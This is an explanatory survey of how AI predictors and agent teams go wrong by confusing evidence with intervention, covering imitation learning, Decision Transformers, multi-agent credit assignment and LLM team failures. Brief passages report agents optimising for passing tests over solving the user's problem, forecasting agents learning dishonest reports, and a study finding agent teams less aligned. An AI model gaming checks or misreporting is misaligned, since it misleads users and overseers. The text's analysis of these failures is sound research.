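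1. An expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. The other box holds a frog.
2. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.
3. A model learns from the records that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.
4. The model then takes the expert's place. It can't tell where the prize is, so it picks a box at random.
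5. The model treats its own pick as if the expert had made it. It concludes that the prize must be in that box, so it expects to win for certain, although its real chance is 1/2.

The model has calculated P(prize | a), which is 1, when it should have calculated P(prize | do(a)), which is 1/2. To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose that the model learn from its observations in the ordinary way but treat its own actions as interventions, which are evidence only about what they cause.

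The mistake matters more when the model has to act repeatedly. In one of their simulations, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitating this expert starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. If it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, its new credence that arm 3 is the best will be:

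- if it treats the pull as evidence: (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33
- if it treats the pull as an intervention: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.08

A model that treats its own pull as evidence becomes more confident in an arm that has just failed. In one run, such a model pulled the same bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds. Two of the three such runs settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs with interventions found the best one.

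To train a model this way, Ortega and colleagues have it act while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done at each step. The training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the expert's choice, but the game continues from the model's own action, so the expert must be available throughout. When they wrote, learning the same thing from recordings alone was an open problem, no matter how many recordings there were. If the model opens box 1 and the expert in the recording opened box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A different recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was probably in a different place in that game. The problem disappears if the model has access to everything the expert relied on, and it is small if the model has access to most of it.

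*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes retraining the model on its own actions and their results. The paper tests this on a padlock with 15 switches, ten with settings that were always the same and five with settings that changed from game to game. The experts in its training records knew the whole code, so the model predicted that the lock would open as soon as it had set the last five switches. Retraining reduced the gap between its predictions and the true chance of success by about seven eighths. The model opened the lock only slightly more often (17% of the time instead of 16%), because it still had to guess.

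Retraining works here because the model lacks the information the expert had. Suppose the firm replaces its managers with a program that imitates them but can't detect a project's condition. The program rescues half of all projects, regardless of whether they are in trouble. At first it predicts that rescued projects will succeed 50% of the time, because in the old records a rescue was a sign of trouble. But it rescues troubled and healthy projects at the same rate, so the rescued ones succeed 65% of the time and the rest 55%, which are the causal values. Its blind imitation therefore serves as the experiment that the firm gave up when it obeyed its adviser.

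### Asking for a high return

Another way to make a predictor act is to specify the result in advance. A *Decision Transformer* learns from records to predict which action someone took, given their situation and the total reward they went on to get. To use it, a person specifies a high reward, and the model takes the action it predicts.

Suppose that people in the records chose equally often between a certain 5 and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. Everyone who got 10 had gambled. A model that someone asks for 10 will therefore always gamble:

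- P(gamble | U = 10) = 1
- E[U | do(gamble)] = 0.1 × 10 = 1
- E[U | do(certain 5)] = 5

There is no confounder here, so the evidential values are also 1 and 5, and evidential decision theory recommends the certain 5 too. The model goes wrong because it predicts which action is likely given a good result, instead of what result each action leads to. It learns only from the winners, which leaves out the people who gambled and lost.

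*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that asking for less doesn't always help. In its example, the records contain equal numbers of three actions. One always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If someone asks the model for 1, it takes the risky action a third of the time, because a third of the people who earned 1 had taken it. It therefore averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17, and more data would not change this.

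They prove that such a model can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that someone reached it gives no information about their luck. Their method therefore sorts the records into groups that reveal what people did but not how lucky they were, and labels each record with its group's *average* reward. With these labels, the gamble in the first example counts as 1, so a model asked for 5 takes the certain 5. In tests with a maximum score of 1, this method scored 1.0 on the gambling problem, 0.99 on the board game Connect Four and 0.81 on the number puzzle 2048. Asking directly for a high reward scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

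### Expecting to make someone else's mistakes

Douglas and colleagues identify a further problem they call *predictor-policy incoherence*, which can arise even without hidden information. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses.

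If the records come from people who played at random, those who started with a diamond won only a quarter of the time, because most of them failed to choose two more. Only a third of the winners had started with a diamond, so a model asked to win will start with a heart two thirds of the time. When it does start with a diamond, it will always choose two more, since every winner who started that way had done so. The model could therefore win every game by starting with a diamond, but it wins only two thirds of the time because it usually starts with a heart, as most past winners did.

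Retraining the model on its own winning games solves the problem. The probability that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, because each round doubles the odds. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal way of playing in any game with a fixed number of steps, finitely many situations and actions, and a win or loss at the end. Every action must have some probability at the start, a condition the firm violated when it stopped rescuing projects altogether. The goal must also be a win. If someone keeps asking a model for exactly 10 in the gambling example, it will gamble however often they retrain it, because the certain 5 never produces a 10.

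Douglas and colleagues had a small model play noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. They did not test large language models.

### Do language models believe their own output?

A language model generates one word at a time, based on the text so far, including its own output. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In most of its training text, a writer who named an author knew who it was, so the model may treat its guess as evidence and repeat it with more confidence. Its earlier mistakes may also suggest that the writer is careless, making further mistakes the most likely continuation.

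Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model's earlier errors can lead it to make more. They gave models a number for each word in a list and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. They then replaced earlier answers with wrong ones. The more answers they replaced, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, and this was true even of very large models. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

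Other tests suggest that reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases in which a model read a wrong solution to a number puzzle and correctly judged it wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without seeing the wrong solution, while Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions after a mistake appeared in the conversation, and more than three quarters of their wrong answers repeated such a mistake. The models repeated users' mistakes as well as their own, so some of this is a general tendency to follow whatever is in the text.

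Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires a model to distinguish its own words from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models can do this after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Llama-3.1-70B was much more certain about the next word when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. The version without post-training showed almost no difference. The effect was nearly absent in the smallest models and grew with size. But a model can recognise its own words without treating them as interventions. Its greater certainty could come from having planned what to say next, or from taking its own words as evidence.

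For an agent that uses software, the record of its actions may also differ from what actually happened. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents just after they had changed a database. They then edited the record to report a success or a failure, and separately kept or undid the change itself. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over from there and completed the whole task this often:

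| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The change is not in the database | 28% | 45% |

Agents that always checked the database would have done equally well with either record. The effect was clear in six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested. Some of it may come from the wording, because the failure message was explicit that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a routine confirmation. Trusting the record is also usually reasonable. Before the researchers interfered, all 72 changes recorded as successful were in the database.

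On a different set of tasks, agents often made mistakes without any interference. In 393 of the 1,074 tasks they declared finished, they had entered a wrong value and received confirmation that it was saved. Pakhomov and colleagues paused agents after such errors and tried two ways of giving the correct value to the model that took over. With a note pointing out the mistake, the model got 66% of the remaining items right, compared with 51% with a note that had no useful content. But when the researchers rewrote the record so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value already, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The wrong value was still there, and the model no longer had any reason to look for it in what the record showed.

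## Why do AI agents working as a team miss the best joint action?

When several AI agents learn together, what each one learns about an action depends on what its partners were doing when it tried that action. An agent may try its part of the best joint action, get a terrible result because a partner did something else, and stop trying it, so it learns nothing more about that action.

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies this problem in agents that all receive the same reward. An *independent learner* works like the trial-and-error learners that Bell and colleagues put into Newcomb's problem. It estimates the average reward for each of its own actions and ignores what its partners did.

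### The climbing game

In their climbing game, two agents each choose one of three actions at the same moment, and both receive the reward shown:

| | Partner's first | Partner's second | Partner's third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Second action | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Third action | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The last column shows an agent's average reward if its partner chooses at random, as a new learner roughly does. The third action has the highest average for the agent and also for its partner, whose averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore drift towards the third action, which gives a reward of 5, although they could get 11 if both chose the first.

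Neither agent has made an error. Each average is the causal value of the agent's own action, given its partner's present habits. But the team controls both actions, and what it needs to know is that E[U | do(first, first)] = 11. (Two copies of one program would find this pair if each assumed that the other will do the same, because they would compare only 11, 7 and 5.)

Claus and Boutilier's learners did improve a little after reaching the third pair. One agent found that its second action yields a reward of 6 when its partner chooses the third. The partner then found that switching to its own second action raises the reward to 7. They stayed stuck there, like the firm's two divisions. If the partner chooses only between its first and second actions, an agent's own first action looks best only when the partner chooses its first more than 73% of the time.

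The penalty for failing to match affects how often learners miss the best pair. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two pairs of actions earn a reward of 10 and a safe pair earns 2, but the agents are penalized if each chooses its action from a different 10-point pair. With a random partner, the safe action has the better average reward whenever the penalty exceeds 8. In their simulations, larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach a 10-point pair. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect *relative overgeneralization*. An agent undervalues an action that works only with close coordination, because the action's average reward includes the times when the agent's partners didn't coordinate.

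### Knowing the whole table

Giving the agents more information does not necessarily solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested *joint-action learners*, which see their partner's choices and keep a separate estimate for each pair of actions. Such a learner can find out that the first pair gives a reward of 11. But to choose its own action, it weights each pair's estimate by how often its partner has chosen the other action in that pair, so it ends up with almost the same averages as an independent learner. In a simple matching game, joint-action learners did only slightly better than independent learners.

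*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) contrasts this with a central learner that keeps one table for the whole team and acts on its best entry. The two learners can have identical tables, but only the central one uses it to choose a joint action.

Modern systems often combine the two approaches. During training, a central *critic* with access to all the information estimates how well each combination of actions will do. The agents use these estimates to adjust their behaviour, and later act without the critic. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, on average, an accurate central critic changes each agent's behaviour in exactly the same direction as a separate critic with access only to that agent's side. They trained agents on the climbing game 50 times with each kind of critic, and both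 kinds led to the third pair. A single controller that chose both actions always found the first.

The central critic can even make training noisier. Suppose one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns a reward of 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and any other pair earns 0. If the drink is equally likely to be milk or vodka, a separate critic always estimates the value of cereal at 1.5. A central critic estimates it at 3 with milk and 0 with vodka, so its estimates have the same average but vary more.

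Claus and Boutilier got better results by changing how agents use the table. An *optimistic* agent values each action by the best result it could have if the partner cooperated. In the climbing game these values are 11, 7 and 5, so two optimistic agents both choose their first action. Pure optimism fails in the penalty game because two pairs are equally good and the agents may aim for different ones. Claus and Boutilier therefore multiplied each action's best result by the chance that the partner would match it. In preliminary experiments with a penalty of 10, agents using this rule ended up at one of the best pairs every time.

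Optimism is riskier for an independent learner. It could ignore low rewards, assuming that its partner was still learning. But if rewards also depend on luck, ignoring the low ones would lead it to prefer gambles, as a model does when asked for a high return.

### Comparing the result with what would have happened

Training a team is also difficult because each agent's effect is hard to distinguish from everyone else's. Suppose 100 agents each add either 0 or 1 to a shared total, at random. An agent that switches from 0 to 1 raises the total by 1, but the other 99 make it vary by about 5. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times to estimate its own effect to within about 0.5.

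David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed giving each agent a *difference reward* instead. If G is the team's result, agent i receives:

D = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i's action replaced by a default)

In the example, with 0 as the default, an agent gets 1 for adding 1 and 0 for adding nothing, whatever the others do. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the "wonderful life" reward, after a film in which a man sees how his town would have fared without him. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action, so an action that raises D raises the team's result by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that the same holds for any reward that subtracts from G something only the other agents control.

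Difference rewards can help a team reach the best joint action much sooner. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* simulated agents that choose when to visit a bar, which is best when it is neither empty nor crowded. In one version, agents that each received the whole team's result as their reward took 1,250 weeks to reach the best arrangement, five times as long as agents with difference rewards. A scheme that divided the team's result into individual rewards did very badly and got worse over time.

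Difference rewards require someone to pick a default action and to work out what would have happened under it. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements with a method called COMA. A central critic learns Q, the expected team result for each combination of actions. It then compares the agent's action with the agent's own usual behaviour, holding the others' actions fixed:

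A = Q(a, others' actions) − the sum over all a′ of π(a′) × Q(a′, others' actions)

Here π(a′) is the probability that the agent would have chosen a′. If the partner in the climbing game chose its first action, an agent that chooses at random has an expected payoff of (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3. Its own first action therefore gets a credit of 11 + 6.3 = 17.3.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in battles from the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent controlled each unit and saw only its surroundings. With three marines, COMA's agents won 87% of battles on average, compared with 47% and 56% for two kinds of independent learner. Agents trained with the same central critic but without the counterfactual comparison won 83%, so most of the gain over independent learners came from the critic. In the hardest scenario, COMA's agents won 47% of battles and the independent learners won 19% and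 27%, but units following a simple hand-written rule won 63%.

Neither method solves the climbing game. The table shows the average credit for each action when both agents choose at random and the default is the third action:

| | Team reward | Difference reward | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | −6.3 | −8.0 | −2.9 |
| Second action | −5.7 | −7.3 | −2.2 |
| Third action | 1.7 | 0 | 5.1 |

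Each method subtracts the same average amount from all three actions, so the third still comes out 8 ahead of the first. Foerster and colleagues prove that their comparison doesn't change the average direction of learning, and that COMA reaches a local maximum, a policy that no small change would improve. Counterfactual credit gives each agent a less noisy answer to "what did my action add, given what the others did?", but the agents in the climbing game already had the right answer.

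### Training agents to forecast for one chooser

A designer can also avoid the problem by taking the joint choice away from the agents. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation with randomised choices, the agents are learning programs that make forecasts, and a central program alone decides. It picks one of two urns, and its goal is to pick a "red" one, in which two thirds of the balls are red. In the other kind, only a third are. Each agent privately sees one ball from one of the urns, and the agents take turns revising a shared forecast. With 90% probability, the central program picks the urn forecast as more likely to be red, and otherwise it picks the other urn. It pays each agent for improving the forecast, and scales the payment as in the solar and wind example.

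With 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents, the team's final forecasts became about as accurate as those of a single learner that saw every ball. Training took longer for the single learner as the number of balls rose, but not for the team.

When the central program always chose the favourite, some agents working alone learned to understate the chances of the urn they hadn't sampled. In teams of three, the first agent exaggerated the chances of both urns, and the other two learned to correct the exaggeration. The final forecasts were still accurate, but the first agent collected most of the reward. The dishonest equilibria that theory allows may therefore do less harm in practice than feared, at least with these simple learners and this reporting order.

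In the climbing game, the agents would use the same approach to forecast the result of each of the nine pairs of actions, and a central program would choose a pair, so no agent would have to guess what its partner will do. But ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations, so this works only for small teams or for tasks that someone has already reduced to a few plans.

### When a lead agent delegates

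Teams of language models often have a lead agent that divides up a task, sends the pieces to subagents, reads their answers and decides what to do. The agents write to each other in turn, which removes one cause of trouble in the climbing game. If one agent announces its action and its partner chooses the best reply, the first agent has to compare only the payoffs 11, 7 and 5. But the lead agent can still ask its subagents for the wrong quantity.

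Suppose a shop owner complains that the website sometimes charges customers twice. The lead agent is considering a quick patch and a rewrite of the payment code. It asks a subagent how likely each plan is to pass the existing tests, and picks the likelier one. A plan that fails the tests is useless, but a plan that passes them may not solve the owner's problem:

| | Passes the tests | Solves the problem if it passes | Passes and solves the problem |
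|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Rewrite | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The subagent correctly reports 0.95 and 0.80, so the lead agent chooses the patch. The figures are free of confounding, but they are the causal values of passing the tests. A more capable subagent would report the same figures.

The lead agent could instead ask for the last column or add a test that tries to reproduce the double charge. If the new test never rejects a real solution, it has to catch only about a third of the false ones to make the rewrite the plan more likely to pass. As with biased forecasts, the tests don't have to measure the owner's interests perfectly, as long as they rank the plans correctly.

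The subagent could also make the rescue adviser's mistake. If it judges patches by their success rate in past jobs, and the lead agent chose patches only for simple faults in those jobs, that rate will overstate the chance that a patch fixes a difficult fault.

### Which failures involve the wrong question?

The best-known study of how such teams fail is by Cemri and Pan (2025) and colleagues. As they describe in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they examined 150 records of teams at work with the help of human experts and sorted the failures into 14 types. They then used the scheme to label more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the three groups into which the types fall:

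- faults in the design, such as ambiguous instructions and unclear roles
- misalignment between agents, such as failed communication and conflicting objectives
- inadequate checking of the result

These groups show where a fault occurred, but not whether an agent answered the wrong question. One test is whether the team would still have failed if every agent had done its own assignment perfectly. If so, the fault lies in the assignments or in how the team combines the answers.

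In one of Cemri and Pan's cases, a team of agents wrote a chess program that passed its superficial checks but broke the rules of chess. This is a clear mismatch between what the checks tested and what the user wanted, and the program would still have been wrong even if those checks had been flawless. When the researchers added a step that checked the work against the user's overall goal, the success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points. Conflicting objectives are also mismatches, since two agents can each do exactly what they were told and undo each other's work.

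Lost messages and overlooked bugs are ordinary errors, which better models or more careful software should reduce. When an instruction is ambiguous, an agent may make an ordinary error by misreading what a careful reader would understand, or it may make no such error and follow a reasonable reading that isn't what the lead agent meant.

Missing information is harder to classify. Suppose one subagent knows that the shop's customers pay in two currencies, and another writes the payment code without knowing this. The second may write the best code possible given what it knows. *Global Coherence* (2026) studies failures in which a team is wrong even though every agent in it is right. In its experiments, changing how the models reasoned didn't remove these failures, but making sure that an agent had the missing information did. This resembles the first firm's problem, in which no rule could derive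 the right choice from the adviser's two figures.

Agents often fail to combine what each of them knows even when their messages get through, according to *ToMAS* (2026). *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because several causes can interact. For both reasons, the published counts don't show what share of failures come from mismatched questions. Researchers could measure that share by replacing one agent's answer with a correct one and checking whether the team still fails.

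### What was a message worth?

Developers can also train the members of a language-model team together, but if they reward every agent for the team's result, an agent can earn credit for work it didn't do. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied pairs in which a Thinker writes out its reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a math question. They credit the Thinker with the pair's result minus the result the Solver gets alone, so the Thinker earns nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway.

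On a test of 500 questions, this raised the accuracy of four models by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points compared with a shared reward. Other results were uneven. On a smaller test, one model's score rose from 25% to 35% and another's fell from 57.5% to 45%. The new method also used more computation than the shared reward, which may explain part of even the consistent gains.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace a message instead of removing it. They return the team to the moment before the message, sample several alternatives, and let the rest of the team finish the task several times after each one. The credit is:

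credit for a message = average result after it − average result after the alternatives

Suppose a Reasoner writes four plans, and an Actor tries each plan four times, succeeding 3, 2, 2 and 1 times. The first plan's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three, or 0.75 − (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.33.

Measuring a message's credit by removing it gives a different result from replacing it with another message. If a Solver succeeds 60% of the time without a plan, 70% with a mediocre plan and 80% with a good one, the mediocre plan's credit is +0.1 when it is removed and −0.1 when it is replaced with the good plan. Chen, Sun and colleagues show that removal shifts the credit of every message at the same point by the same amount. This shift doesn't affect the choice between two plans, but it does affect comparisons between the Thinker's contribution and another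 agent's.

One test measured how well the method ranks alternative messages. Rankings from four attempts per message had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 separate attempts, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two sets of 16 attempts had a correlation of only 0.73, so there was little room to do better. A critic that predicted the results instead of running the attempts reached 0.29. A two-agent team trained with the method scored 8.28 percentage points higher on the same 500 questions than a team trained with the stronger of two existing methods.

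A rerun is a fair test only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has changed a database or sent an email, restoring the text doesn't undo those actions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that reruns also take a lot of compute in long tasks. Rerunning was the only method in that survey's collection that measured the counterfactual credit of single messages.

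Even exact credit doesn't remove the difficulty seen in the climbing game, because the reruns use the other agents as they are now. Suppose the Actor succeeds with 60% of plain plans and 30% of compact ones, but would succeed with 90% of compact plans after some practice. The reruns correctly measure the current rates of 60% and 30%, so training discourages compact plans and the Actor never gets the practice it needs to reach 90%.

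### Teams compared with a single agent

If dividing a task causes these problems, a single agent with the same resources might do better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They gave every arrangement the same tools and a similar total budget of computation, and ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task. The success rates for a single agent and for a team under a lead agent were:

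| Task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | 28% |

Using a team changed results by an average of −0.3% across all tasks and team designs, but individual changes ranged from +80.8% to −70.0%. The small differences in the software results mean little, since each model attempted only 20 of those tasks.

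The large differences depend on whether the task can be divided into independent parts. In financial research, one agent can study company filings while another studies the news, and a better answer from one rarely makes the other's work less useful. If the team's result is the sum of what the agents contribute, the best action for each agent is also part of the best joint action. In the crafting game, however, each step depends on the one before. The lead agent assigned one subagent to look up a recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to craft the object, although the first two jobs were unnecessary. This is mostly an example of wasting a fixed budget rather than of answering the wrong question.

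Checking also limits errors, which by Kim and colleagues' measure multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a lead agent that reviewed their work. Teams tended to help less once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. The study used models from 2025. Stronger models exceed 45% on more tasks, so there may be fewer tasks where a team helps. *ToMAS* cites other studies in which the simpler of two systems generally does better when both have the same budget.

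Working as a team can affect agents' alignment as well as their task success. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) tested teams with business goals and found the pattern in its title. One possible reason is that a subagent with a narrow assignment sees too little of the plan to notice that it would harm someone. Another possible reason is that the lead agent passes on only the business goal.

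*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) adds that the existing rules for when to use a team come from tests without a user. It argues that when agents serve users, the burden of proof is on whoever proposes a team. In the shop example, the owner might mention halfway through that the double charges happen only with refunds. A single agent would know this at once, but a lead agent would have to work out which of its subagents' answers were now obsolete.
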